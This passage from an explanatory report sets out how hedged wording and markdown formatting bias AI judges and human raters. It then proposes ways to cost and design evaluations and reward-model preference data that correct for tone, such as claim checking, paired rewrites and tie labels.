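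Replacing raters with AI judges makes labels cheaper but does not remove the effect of tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also gave five AI judges the trivia answers together with reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but only 73.7% with them. When a small Llama model was the judge, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the answers when they were hedged. Most of the judges were more sensitive to hedges than the nine people were, and changing the prompt reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

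These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on answers with 11 added features, one of them emotional tone. With a detailed rubric, the judges generally scored the altered answers lower than the originals instead of rewarding the added features. A lower score for an unchanged claim would still be a tone effect, though. The researchers had also selected original answers with very high scores, which left little room for an alteration to raise them.

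Formatting affects AI judges too. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared answers that used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to plain-text versions of the same content. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. Asking the judges to reason step by step only partly reduced the bias, so Soumik recommends giving answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* warns that correction can also go too far, because a corrected judge may declare a tie when people agree that one answer is better.

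How well AI judges match people depends on the task. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels for claims in peer reviews agreed with the human consensus 90.3% of the time. In *NewsBench*, an AI judge reached an F1 score of only 0.69 against expert labels. Neither figure measures how the judges respond to tone, so a developer has to test them on the same paired rewrites that human raters see.

Programs that check a calculation or run code are unaffected by tone, but they work only for some questions. They can also miss errors outside the cases they test, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

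### A small evaluation

At the cost Niwa and colleagues reported, a developer comparing two chatbots on 200 answers would pay about $17,000 to check every claim. Only a quarter of the claims in their dataset directly answered the question, so checking just those would cost about $4,300, plus the work of identifying them.

| Step, in order | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use a program to check any answers it can score | A program that checks only the result ignores the wording |
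| Split the other answers into claims and store hedges separately | Inference: no direct comparison with whole-answer labels in different tones |
| Give raters reference answers or sources | Direct test of hedges and boosters with reference answers, but only nine raters |
| Choose raters who know the subject | Direct test with planted errors, but for preference labels and without varying confidence |
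| Ask about truth before style or quality | Direct test of checking errors before giving an overall score; inference for tone |
| Offer "cannot tell" and pay for accuracy on claims of known truth | Inference from Marcoccia and colleagues |
| Include paired rewrites and correct the totals for each tone | Direct measurement of the project's own raters |

If money runs short, the developer should cut the number of claims before cutting the sources or the paired rewrites. Neutral rewriting is less useful here, because a reference answer already helps raters judge the facts and each rewrite would need its own check.

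### A large preference dataset

Checking every claim in 50,000 pairs of answers is unrealistic, because it would cost about $8.5 million if the answers were as long as those in Niwa and colleagues' dataset. A developer can instead check mathematics and code with programs, and send questions on medicine, law and other specialist subjects to experts. For the remaining factual questions, raters should open a source and mark any important false statement before they choose an answer. The recommendation to require a source is inferred from the experiments on reference answers and verification buttons. Hosking and colleagues' work directly supports marking errors first, but not as a way to reduce the effects of tone.

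The developer should then have experts check the claims in a random sample of answers, which would cost about $42,000 for 500 answers. These checks would show how often the preferred answer was false, and whether preferred answers that sounded confident were false more often. Mixing a few hundred paired rewrites into the raters' ordinary work would show how much of the difference is due to tone.

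It is better to add pairs that make the same claim in two equally justified tones, labelled as ties, than to rewrite the whole dataset in neutral wording. Rewriting everything would leave few hedges in the training data, so the reward model's treatment of them would depend on what the underlying language model had already learned. With the added pairs, the Bradley–Terry penalty for a tie is smallest when both versions have the same reward, so training should push their scores together. This follows from the formula, but the experiments described here did not test it on a chatbot.

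After training, the developer should score new paired rewrites with the reward model, because a small preference in the labels can become a large one in the rewards. *WorldPM* (2025) recommends separating style from content when testing preference models, and reports results with and without an adjustment for style. If the reward model still scores answers lower for justified hedges, the developer can try Fein and colleagues' correction inside the model before paying for new labels.
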